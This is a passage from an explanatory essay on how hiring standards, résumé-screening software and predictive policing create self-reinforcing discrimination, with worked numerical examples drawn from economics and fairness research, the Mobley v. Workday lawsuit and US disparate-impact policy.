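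### Why accurate predictions keep the gap

Employers in the example have accurate beliefs about both groups. An algorithm with plenty of data on both would estimate the same percentages, and its predictions would satisfy calibration. The hiring decisions would still violate equal opportunity, because employers hire every trained worker in W but only half of those in B. More data wouldn't help, because B's lower rate of training is real. But that rate is a response to the hiring standard, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a fixed fact about the group.

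No single employer can restore workers' incentive to invest in skills by relaxing its hiring standards. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so one lenient firm hardly changes the benefit they expect from training, and that firm would lose money on the applicants it accepted.

The recurrence from the first section needs adjusting here because k is not constant. Each generation starts without any inherited disadvantage, so p is zero, and employers judge everyone correctly, so b is also zero. The 24-point gap in training still reproduces itself, so k is 1. If something raised B's training rate to 51% for one generation, however, it would pass this example's tipping point of 50%. Employers would then hire people in B whose results were unclear, and 64% of the next generation would train. The gap would vanish, so k would be zero. A temporary push can therefore close the gap permanently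 if it is large enough, but a slightly smaller one has no lasting effect.

A perfect test would also close the gap in training, but real hiring tests are far from perfect. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) proves that if one rule can identify the trained people in every group without error, there is only one steady state in which anyone trains, and identical groups train at the same rate. In the example, that rate would be 80%.

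### When a quota equalises skills

The simplest remedy is to make employers apply one standard to everyone. If group B makes up 10% of applicants, about 62% of all applicants have trained, so employers who ignored group membership would hire everyone with an unclear result. B's training rate would then rise to 64%. Coate and Loury set this remedy aside because a regulator rarely sees everything an employer knows about an applicant. Their objection is weaker for hiring software, since an auditor can inspect its inputs and cutoff.

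They instead studied demographic parity, a quota that requires employers to put the same share of each group into skilled jobs. Its effect in the example depends on the size of the groups.

If the groups are equally large, employers meet the quota by hiring everyone in B whose test result is unclear and rejecting about half of the people in W whose result is unclear. That costs them less than hiring people in B who failed the test. B's training rate rises to 64%, while W's falls to 52% at first and then recovers to 64%. If the government then abolishes the quota, hiring and training rates will stay the same.

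If B is only 10% of the workforce, there are nine people in W for every person in B, so employers find it cheaper to meet the quota by hiring people in B who failed the test than by turning away people in W. They eventually hire 44% of those who failed, which gives an untrained person in B a 55% chance of the job. Training raises that chance by only 45 points, worth $36,000, so B's training rate falls from 40% to 36%. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. Employers' low opinion of B's training is still correct, and if the quota ends, they return to the old standard and the share of B in skilled jobs drops from 71% to 20%. With these numbers, the quota backfires when B makes up less than 12.5% of the workforce.

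"Backfires" here refers to the quota's effect on skills. While the quota lasts, people in B spend less on training and are far more likely to have a skilled job, so keeping it could pass a welfare test that gave enough weight to their incomes, even though employers lose.

Coate and Loury prove that a quota always equalises skills if raising the standard always reduces the share of a group that employers hire, even after workers respond by training more or less. Roughly speaking, this condition holds if the test reveals little about training, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the most encouraging standard. Neither applies in the example, where training costs $50,000 on average and its largest possible benefit is $64,000. An accurate test can make a quota more harmful to skills, because it gives both groups good reason to train without a quota.

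Paying workers is usually safer. If the government gave people in B a $10,000 bonus for getting a skilled job, their training rate would rise to 45%, then fall back to 40% when the payments stopped. A bonus slightly above $20,000 would push the rate past 50%, employers would relax their standard, and the government could then phase the bonus out. A moderate payment to employers for each person they hired from B would also work, but if it exceeded the $50,000 they lose on an untrained worker, they would hire everyone and nobody would train. Bonuses for workers fail if employers refuse to hire anyone from a group, since nobody trains for a job she has no chance of getting. Coate and Loury think a quota may be the only remedy in that case.

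### Parity only at entry

*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2018) proposes a quota that applies only to people's first jobs. In the model, workers start in temporary jobs, where firms must hire the same share of each group. They later compete for permanent jobs, where firms can hire whomever they like.

The groups have the same range of ability, but one has a worse reputation, meaning fewer of its members have recently done well in skilled jobs. Hu and Chen assume that this makes training more expensive for the next generation, because groups with lower social standing have fewer resources. Ignoring group membership worked in the earlier example, but here it can preserve the gap. If firms demand the same amount of training from everyone, the higher costs keep out some able people in the disadvantaged group, and its reputation stays low. Requiring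 parity at entry makes firms accept less training from that group for a while, so equally able people from both groups get in.

Suppose 70% of new workers from one group are qualified, compared with 50% from the other. Suppose also that workers who make an effort do well 90% of the time, while those who don't make an effort do well 60% of the time if they are qualified and 40% if they aren't. If 70% of qualified and 40% of unqualified workers make the effort, then 75% of the first group and 71% of the second do well. The 20-point gap in qualifications becomes a 4-point gap in performance. The groups' reputations move closer together, and so do the next generation's training costs. Eventually, firms would hire equal shares even without the rule.

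In this example, the groups would drift apart again only if a 4-point gap in performance produced a gap of more than 20 points in the next generation's qualifications. Hu and Chen assume in their proof that it can produce a gap of at most 4 points. They may well be right, but their conclusion depends on how strongly reputation affects training costs, which they did not measure.

A patronizing equilibrium is less of a danger in this model because firms can see how much training each applicant has and hire nobody without some. Permanent employers then judge workers by their own performance, so getting a first job easily doesn't guarantee a career.

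Hu and Chen also show when the final outcome is better for some people and worse for nobody. The main condition is that firms want more skilled workers than they can find, even at the highest wage they will pay. Suppose they want 100, and group-blind hiring gives them 70 from the advantaged group and 10 from the other. If parity at entry raises the 10 to 25, nobody has to lose a permanent job. If firms wanted only 80, the extra 15 would displace other workers or lower wages.

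Even when firms are short of workers, parity at entry keeps some people in the advantaged group out of temporary jobs. Hu and Chen argue that these people lose nothing, since they would not have been good enough for permanent jobs. That seems to overlook the wages they would have earned in the temporary ones. The comparison also covers only the final steady state, and Hu and Chen accept that outcomes before then may not be fair to either individuals or groups.

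### One cutoff for different groups

Coate and Loury assume that trained people in both groups produce the same signals to employers. In practice, equally qualified people from different groups may have different test scores or letters of recommendation. Liu, Wilson and colleagues extended the model to such cases and found that a single hiring rule can leave either group with a smaller share of qualified workers than the other.

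In an example adapted from Liu and colleagues, scores run from 0 to 100. In group 1, trained people score above 40 and untrained people score below 40, while in group 2 the dividing line is 80. The job is worth $60,000, and training costs again range evenly from zero to $100,000.

| Cutoff | Group 1 trained | Group 2 trained | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for everyone | 60% | 30% | Yes |
| 57 for everyone | 43% | 43% | No |
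| 80 for everyone | 20% | 60% | Yes |
| 40 for group 1, 80 for group 2 | 60% | 60% | Yes |

A cutoff of 40 lets in half of group 2's untrained members, which weakens their reason to train, much as patronizing does. A cutoff of 80 shuts out two-thirds of group 1's trained members. The cutoff of 57 treats the groups equally, but after any small disturbance the employer's most profitable choice moves towards 40 or 80.

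Separate cutoffs solve the problem here because the score identifies trained people perfectly within each group. If scores are noisy even within a group, separate cutoffs can do harm. In Coate and Loury's model, employers already use separate standards, and those standards hold B back.

Liu and colleagues simulated noisy scores using the 2003 US credit data from the lending models. When costs were evenly spread, separate rules raised qualification rates for white and Asian people and lowered them for Black and Hispanic people. Each change was less than 3 percentage points. Other assumptions about costs produced much larger effects, and whether a group gained or lost could depend on its starting point.

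They also prove that making training cheaper always creates a steady state with more trained people, even when scores are noisy, though the group may not reach it. In the simulation, cheaper training for Black people generally raised their rate, but very large subsidies lowered the rates of other groups. With separate rules, the largest subsidies even reduced the Black group's own average rate, because standards and training began to rise and fall in a cycle. The costs and people's responses to them were assumed, so the simulation can't show how real people would react.

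### Evidence from supermarkets and laboratories

There is good evidence that managers' beliefs can affect how well people work. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied 204 new cashiers in 34 French supermarkets. The cashiers had six-month contracts and worked under different managers on different days. A computer program set their shifts, and they couldn't request particular ones, so they did not choose their managers.

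The researchers measured managers' bias with a timed sorting task that tests how readily someone associates North African names with words for bad employees. About two-thirds of managers showed moderate to severe bias. Because a biased manager might also be a bad manager for everyone, the researchers compared each manager's effect on minority cashiers (those with North African or sub-Saharan African names) with the same manager's effect on other cashiers.

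Under more biased managers, minority cashiers were absent more often, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. They were also less likely to stay after their shifts. Cashiers' pay depended on the time they worked, and Glover and colleagues estimate that the bias lowered minority cashiers' earnings by 2.5%. In a later survey, minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers, which suggests that those managers had spent less time with them. They did not report that biased managers disliked them, so open hostility doesn't seem to explain their weaker performance.

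Minority and majority cashiers at the store performed about equally well on average, which hid the effect of manager bias. With unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more customers than majority cashiers and were half as likely to be absent. One explanation is that the firm had held minority applicants to a higher standard when hiring. Employers who relied on the averages would underestimate how well minority applicants could perform under fair managers, and so would software trained on past hires.

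This belief is self-fulfilling because it affects workers' effort. Glover and colleagues compared the same cashiers on different days, when their skills were the same, so the study can't show whether bias discourages people from acquiring skills in the first place. It also can't show lasting effects on careers. The stores offered a further contract to 30% to 40% of cashiers, partly based on performance, but the researchers didn't know who got one, and the cashiers had all faced fairly similar amounts of bias over six months.

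Laboratory experiments come closer to testing investment, because participants decide whether to pay for a qualification. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the outcome in which a quota ends the stereotype. They could not reproduce the patronizing equilibrium, because participants invested more than the model predicts. The researchers attributed the extra investment to a certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to a guaranteed outcome. In the example above, trained people in B are certain of a job under the quota, while untrained people have a 55% chance. Real training rarely guarantees a job, so the effect may be weaker outside the laboratory.

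In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) created discrimination in an experimental labour market and then paid firms to hire the disadvantaged workers. The payments nearly eliminated the discrimination while firms were receiving them, and different sizes and durations worked about equally well.

Participants in such experiments quickly learn how employers respond to their choices. Teenagers deciding how hard to study may not meet an employer for years, so they have to guess what standard they will face. If they guess from the experience of older relatives, they may respond to standards that employers have already abandoned, and their group's training rate could stay low long after hiring has become fair.

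## Résumé screening software that learns from past hires

An employer can misjudge a group whose members have all the skills it wants because it has hired so few of them. Like a lender, it has a selective labels problem, because it finds out how good an applicant is only if it hires her. Software that learns from past hires has the same gap in its data. If its estimates for a group are unreliable, it will pick few people from that group, and the next year's data will again include few of them.

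### How hiring can dwindle to nothing

This loop needs no prejudice, and workers don't have to respond by training less. Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, model a firm that hires from several groups with identical skills. In each group, skill follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The firm sees each applicant's skill plus some random noise with variance σ². Like a lender with a noisy credit score, it pulls each estimate towards the group's average, here by dividing what it sees by 1 + σ². It then hires everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff τ. The share of the group it hires is

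**q = 1 − Φ(τ × √(1 + σ²))**

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Because the cutoff is above average, noise reduces hiring, just as it reduced approvals of minority mortgage applicants. In the simplest version of the model, the noise in the next round is

**next σ² = 1 / (N × q)**

where N is the size of the group. The more people the firm hires from a group, the better it judges the next applicants. Only the latest hires count, on the reasoning that the skills employers want keep changing and that staff who can recognise talent in people like themselves eventually leave.

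Baek and Makhdoumi prove that if the cutoff is too high, hiring from the group always falls to zero. With a lower cutoff, the outcome depends on how noisy the firm's information is at the start. The table applies the formulas to two groups, using the values from an example in the paper (N = 12 and τ = 1). With these values, the outcome changes at a noise variance of about 2, which is the level when the firm hired 4.2% of the group in the previous round.

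| Round | Share of group A hired | Share of group B hired |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Eventually | 6.7% | 0% |

With perfect information, the firm would hire 16% of each group. Instead, the gap between the groups grows from 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points in ten rounds. In the recurrence, p + k stays above 1 until the firm has almost stopped hiring from B.

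Small groups are at a disadvantage because they supply fewer hires to learn from. If B were twice as large, it would have recovered from the same starting noise, and the firm would eventually have hired 12% of its members. If B were 3% smaller than it is, hiring from it would have fallen to zero from any starting point. The example is therefore close to a tipping point, and real groups may be much safer or unable to recover at all.

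In this model, a large, brief increase in hiring from group B works better than a small, sustained one. Hiring 4% of group B every year for twenty years would have no lasting effect, because that rate is still below the threshold. A single year at A's long-run rate of 6.7% would be enough. Outside the model, Miller (2017), which Li, Raymond and Bergman cite in the study described below, found that temporary affirmative action led to persistent gains in minority representation.

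Hiring probably wouldn't fall to zero in practice, since software can learn what a good programming test looks like from anyone who takes one. Baek and Makhdoumi found that their main results held when they capped the noise, and they saw the same split between zero and steady hiring in a simulation of a more realistic system. The firm in their model also never hires anyone in order to learn, even though better information would help it later.

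### An algorithm that looks for what it doesn't know

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built résumé screening software that gives weight to learning, using 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and one in ten of those they interviewed was hired.

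The researchers trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on those from January 2018 to April 2019. The standard algorithm selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of getting and accepting an offer. The exploring algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty:

**score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty**

Suppose the algorithm's prediction for one applicant is 12%, and it adds a bonus of only 2 points because the company has already interviewed many people like her. For another applicant, the prediction is 9% and the bonus is 8 points because her background is unusual. Their scores are 14 and 17, so the second applicant gets the interview. If people like her do badly, both the prediction and the bonus fall, and the algorithm stops choosing them.

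| | Recruiters | Standard algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Female share of interviewees | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Interviewees who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The standard algorithm more than halved their share of interviews, even though the researchers kept retraining it on the outcomes of people it had selected. So retraining is not enough if the software keeps selecting the same kind of person. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm, it still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

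The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done. Li and colleagues inferred this from similar applicants whom recruiters did interview. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data didn't show, but recruiters saw little beyond the same forms. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those picked by strict recruiters were no more likely to get a job than those picked by lenient ones, which suggests that the strict recruiters had no special insight.

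A bigger limitation is that the study defines "quality" as whether the company's own managers would have hired the person. If those managers were biased, both algorithms learned to predict their bias. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotions for only a few workers, which gave weak evidence that the applicants the algorithms chose were also good at the job.

The study also covers just 16 months, and because it was not a live trial, the algorithms could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had actually interviewed. Over a longer period, the bonuses would shrink, and any lasting gain for Black and Hispanic applicants would depend on how well they did in interviews.

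Many commercial products may have a worse feedback loop than the standard algorithm. According to Li and colleagues, vendors commonly train software to imitate recruiters' past choices, or count everyone who didn't get an interview as a failure. Both methods make past rejections count against similar applicants in the future.

### Compared with people

The recruiters in this study screened résumés poorly. Among the people they interviewed, those whose résumés recruiters would normally favour were no more likely to be hired than the rest. An algorithm with some bias could still do better than these recruiters. The algorithm is also easier to test, since an auditor can submit the same résumé under two names and compare the scores.

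Recent field experiments support the case for automation, though mostly at the interview stage. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every case. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 17% more people still in the job after a month. In *Better Together* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues compared ordinary résumé screening with an AI-led video interview for 37,000 applicants to a junior programming job. About 53% of those selected through the AI interview passed the final human interview, compared with 29% of those selected by résumé. Better selection can help people with unconventional résumés, but a higher average pass rate doesn't show that any gap between groups narrowed.

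Audits of language models as résumé screeners disagree even about who benefits:

- Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that models which match résumés to job descriptions favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests.
- An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had chatbots score about 361,000 invented résumés. Women got higher scores than otherwise identical men, while Black men got lower ones. The differences would change someone's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.
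- Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings*, found that adding realistic details about the employer could produce gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, in favour of Black and female applicants.

Vendors have since replaced most of these models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current products. The disagreement is still informative because the recurrence holds b constant from one period to the next, while a bias that changed direction with each new model or set of instructions would partly cancel out over a career. A small bias shared by every version would do more damage in the long run.

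### Ten applications and one piece of software

Even an unbiased screener can do lasting harm if every employer uses it. Suppose someone applies for ten jobs, and each employer rejects half of its applicants. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is one in 1,024. If all ten employers use the same score and cutoff, they make the same decision, and half of all applicants are rejected by all ten.

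| Ten employers, each rejecting half of applicants | Chance that all ten reject someone |
|---|---|
| All decide independently | 1 in 1,024 |
| One of them rejects everyone in her group, the others decide independently | 1 in 512 |
| Six share one decision, four decide independently | 1 in 32 |
| All share one decision | 1 in 2 |

An applicant's chance of being rejected by every employer barely rises if one employer refuses to hire anyone from their group, but it rises greatly if all employers share the same decision. An audit of any single employer would miss the effect of sharing, since each one still accepts half of its applicants. Sharing also widens the gap, in percentage points, that a small bias creates between groups. If ten employers each reject 55% of one group and 50% of another, independent decisions shut out 0.25% of the first group and 0.10% of the second, while a shared decision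 shuts out 55% and 50%.

Li and colleagues cite a report that 60% of the 100 largest US companies work with one hiring company, HireVue. These companies don't necessarily make the same decisions, because they can choose different tools and settings. Human decisions aren't independent either. Ten recruiters who read the same weak résumé may all reject it, and all be right. The harm from shared software is the extra overlap in mistaken rejections, beyond what human recruiters would produce.

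Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that such overlap can hurt employers too. Suppose two firms are considering the same outstanding applicant. If each firm's recruiters have an independent 50% chance of spotting her, at least one firm will spot her 75% of the time. If both firms switch to the same algorithm, which spots her 60% of the time, each firm judges better than before, but the chance that at least one spots her falls to 60%.

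Most of the evidence that real systems make the same mistakes comes from outside hiring. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on the same data reliably concentrated their errors on the same people. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems that classify text, images and speech, and found more cases that every system got wrong than chance would predict. Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

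A vendor that pools data from hundreds of employers can learn from many more hires in each small group than one employer could, an advantage of shared software that these studies don't capture. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, this is like increasing N, and could keep a group above the threshold. But pooling helps only if some employers keep hiring people the software would reject.

### Mobley v. Workday

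A US lawsuit may test whether a software company is responsible for rejections across many employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023, alleging its screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs he was qualified for, sometimes within an hour or outside business hours.

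No court has decided whether the software discriminates. The rulings so far concern which claims can go ahead, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims, which allege that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In May 2025, she provisionally let other applicants join the age claim. In March 2026, she ruled that federal age discrimination law allows job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In June, she also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she reasoned Workday could be directly liable for its own part in hiring,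 whether or not its customers are liable.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs now want to represent much larger groups. In November 2026, Workday asked the court to refuse this and to break up the existing group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. If Workday is right, the case looks more like ten separate decisions than one shared one. Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

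Workday points out that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence about bias, because most applications fail at any employer. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, recruiters rejected 95% of applicants without any such algorithm. A useful comparison would test whether the gap in rejection rates between groups was wider at the 112 employers.

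The data for that will be hard to get. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that the company could also withhold its own bias-testing data because its lawyers had compiled the data to give legal advice, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

### The US government's new position on disparate impact

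Disparate impact claims matter for learning software because they don't require proof of intent, and the loop in Baek and Makhdoumi's model involves no intention to discriminate. Under Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination, applicants making such a claim have had to show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer could then defend the practice by showing it served a legitimate business purpose, but the applicants could still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

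In June 2026, the Justice Department told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces this law, that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. In the department's view, the law covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes three limits the department proposed. Employers would need to show only that a practice was rational or helpful for their business. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself, not an outside factor, caused the disparity. They would also have to identify an alternative that worked equally well.

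The last limit could protect a standard hiring algorithm even when a more inclusive one exists. An applicant could point to the exploring algorithm, which selected almost six times as large a share of Black and Hispanic people for interviews as the standard one. The employer could reply that an estimated 27% of the people the exploring algorithm selected would be hired, compared with 32% for the standard one. It would not matter that both algorithms did far better than the recruiters.

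The opinion doesn't change the law. It binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private lawsuits, including the one against Workday, and claims under state law can continue. But individuals will have less help from the federal government, which had already begun to drop disparate-impact enforcement in 2025.

The change may also affect how much people know about these systems. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. The EEOC has withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, which could make employers more wary of the short, large push that works best in the model. In July, the agency also voted to propose ending the reports employers file on the make-up of their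 workforces, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Without those reports, researchers would find it harder to notice an employer's hiring from a small group slowly falling towards zero.

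## Predictive policing and the records it creates

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime is likely, and police send patrols there. Officers then record offences they would have missed had they gone elsewhere, and the software uses those records in its next forecast. Hiring software has a similar problem when it learns only from the people an employer has hired.

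The best-studied system is PredPol, from a US company founded in 2012. It divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and ranks them using only the type, place and time of past crimes:

**forecast for a box = μ + the sum, over its past crimes, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)**

Here μ is the box's usual crime rate, θ is how much each crime raises the forecast, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. The model does not use race as an input, but the records it uses depend partly on where police went before.

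### Two neighbourhoods and one officer

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop with an urn of balls, each labelled with one of two neighbourhoods, A or B. Each day, a police force draws a ball, sends its only officer to that neighbourhood, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball for that neighbourhood.

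Suppose crime is equally common in both places and the urn starts with one ball for each. The table shows what happens if every crime the officer finds is in A.

| Crimes found, all in A | Balls for A and B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A | Chance of such a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 75% | 33% |
| 4 | 5 and 1 | 83% | 20% |
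| 9 | 10 and 1 | 91% | 10% |

A run in B is just as likely, so there is a one in five chance that the first nine crimes all come from the same neighbourhood. If the force tossed a coin each day instead, the chance would be one in 256. More data won't correct an early run of luck, because the split of patrols eventually settles at a random level. But luck matters much less when the force starts with more records. If it starts with ten balls for each neighbourhood, there is less than a 2% chance that either ends up with over 75% of patrols.

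Now suppose a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. B has 52.4% of the crime, so Ensign and colleagues say it should get 52.4% of patrols. They prove that in the urn model, every patrol eventually goes to B. A simplified version without chance shows why. Each month, the force divides its patrols in proportion to the crimes it found the month before.

| Month | Share of patrols sent to B |
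|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% |
| 1 | 52.4% |
| 5 | 61.7% |
| 10 | 72.2% |
| 24 | 90.8% |
| 48 | 99.0% |

The split of patrols is exactly right after one month. It then goes wrong because B's records reflect its extra patrols as well as its slightly higher crime rate. The ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A grows by 10% every month until A has almost none.

The speed of the feedback loop depends on how quickly the force discards old records. The original urn keeps every ball, and with such similar crime rates, A's records would have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before B got 90% of patrols. The proof is therefore little guide to what would happen within a human lifetime. Real systems give more weight to recent crimes, which makes the loop much faster. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimates of drug use in two Oakland neighbourhoods, removing 1% of the balls each day. The busier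 neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving nearly all of them.

### Correcting the count

The correction is to draw a second ball after each discovered crime and add the new record only if the two balls represent different areas. If 90% of patrols go to A, the force discards the records of 90% of the crimes it finds in A and 10% of those it finds in B.

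Over 1,000 days, for example, 900 patrols in A would find 90 crimes, and the force would keep 9 of those records. The other 100 patrols, in B, would find 11 crimes, and the force would keep 9.9 records on average. B would then have 52.4% of the remaining records, which matches its true share of crime, even though officers had found about eight times as many crimes in A. The force could make the same correction without discarding data by giving each discovery less weight the more likely a patrol was to be sent to that area. When Ensign and colleagues applied their correction to simulations of PredPol, the forecasts stayed close to the true split, though they were still noisy.

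The correction needs at least a few patrols everywhere, since no weighting can recover crimes from a place that officers never visit. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by simulating 105 versions of a policing system. The rate at which police discovered crime outside the predicted hotspots explained 69% of the variation in long-term unfairness, compared with 5% for the rate inside them. The correction also assumes that a patrol finds the same share of crimes wherever it goes. If officers search people more readily in A, the corrected records will still exaggerate A's crime.

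Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to the same two neighbourhoods, assuming residents report crime equally well in both.

| Weight on residents' reports | Share of patrols B eventually gets |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 52.4% (correct) |

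Reports don't remove the loop, because B's extra patrols still add some extra records. With equal weights, however, the error is only 1.2 percentage points, too small to call a runaway loop. The error grows when the neighbourhoods differ more. If B had twice as much crime as A, it would get 73% of patrols instead of 67%. The loop is likely to be strongest for offences such as drug possession, because they seldom have a victim who calls the police, and weaker for burglary.

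### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's residents. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

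Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This disparity came entirely from the existing records. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them. The forecasts for the targeted places then rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

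PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. HRDAG, the human rights research group behind the study, replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that it chose drugs because health surveys offered an independent comparison. This is a good reason for studying drugs, but the result doesn't automatically apply to burglary, which victims often report.

Another objection is that people don't always use drugs at home. The paper responds that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, not dealing. But patrols mainly see what happens in public, so even if police had patrolled every street equally, their records might not have matched where drug users live.

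### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial of how predictive policing affected arrests. Brantingham co-founded PredPol. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map of 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers didn't know which they had.

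| Arrests | Analyst's days | Algorithm's days |
|---|---|---|
| Black people, inside the boxes | 82 | 182 |
| Latino people, inside the boxes | 67 | 112 |
| White people, inside the boxes | 20 | 32 |
| Black people, whole divisions | 2,245 | 2,164 |
| Latino people, whole divisions | 2,470 | 2,447 |
| White people, whole divisions | 755 | 714 |

Arrests inside the boxes almost doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also had more than twice as many reported crimes as the analysts'. Arrests across the entire divisions hardly changed. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests, either inside the boxes or overall.

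That is reassuring about large, immediate effects, but the test inside the boxes was weak. Black people's share of arrests there rose from 49% to 56%. Within each division, the odds that an arrested person was Black were about 1.4 times as high in the algorithm's boxes, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.1, so the trial could not rule out a doubling of those odds. The division-wide figures are more precise, but they mostly reflect arrests outside the boxes, since only about 6% of arrests on the algorithm's days took place inside them.

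In *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) reanalysed the arrests inside the boxes and concluded that the algorithm had significantly increased arrests of Black people. He is right that a non-significant result doesn't prove there was no effect. But his test seems to treat arrests per 100,000 residents as if they were counts, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. In one division, arrests of Black residents rose from two to nine.

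The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. It ran for only 167 to 239 days in each division. The two kinds of map alternated at random in the same streets, so records from the algorithm's days could influence the analysts' later maps, and vice versa. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, for which the loop should be weak. The researchers also didn't measure stops that ended without an arrest, although arrests make up only 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public.

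### When patrols reduce the records

Patrols can also deter crime, which would leave fewer records and send later patrols elsewhere. The feedback strength, k, would then be negative. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) found signs of both kinds of feedback in a US jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019, the police there added two types of burglary to the crimes PredPol used, which changed the boxes officers received. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without instructions to patrol.

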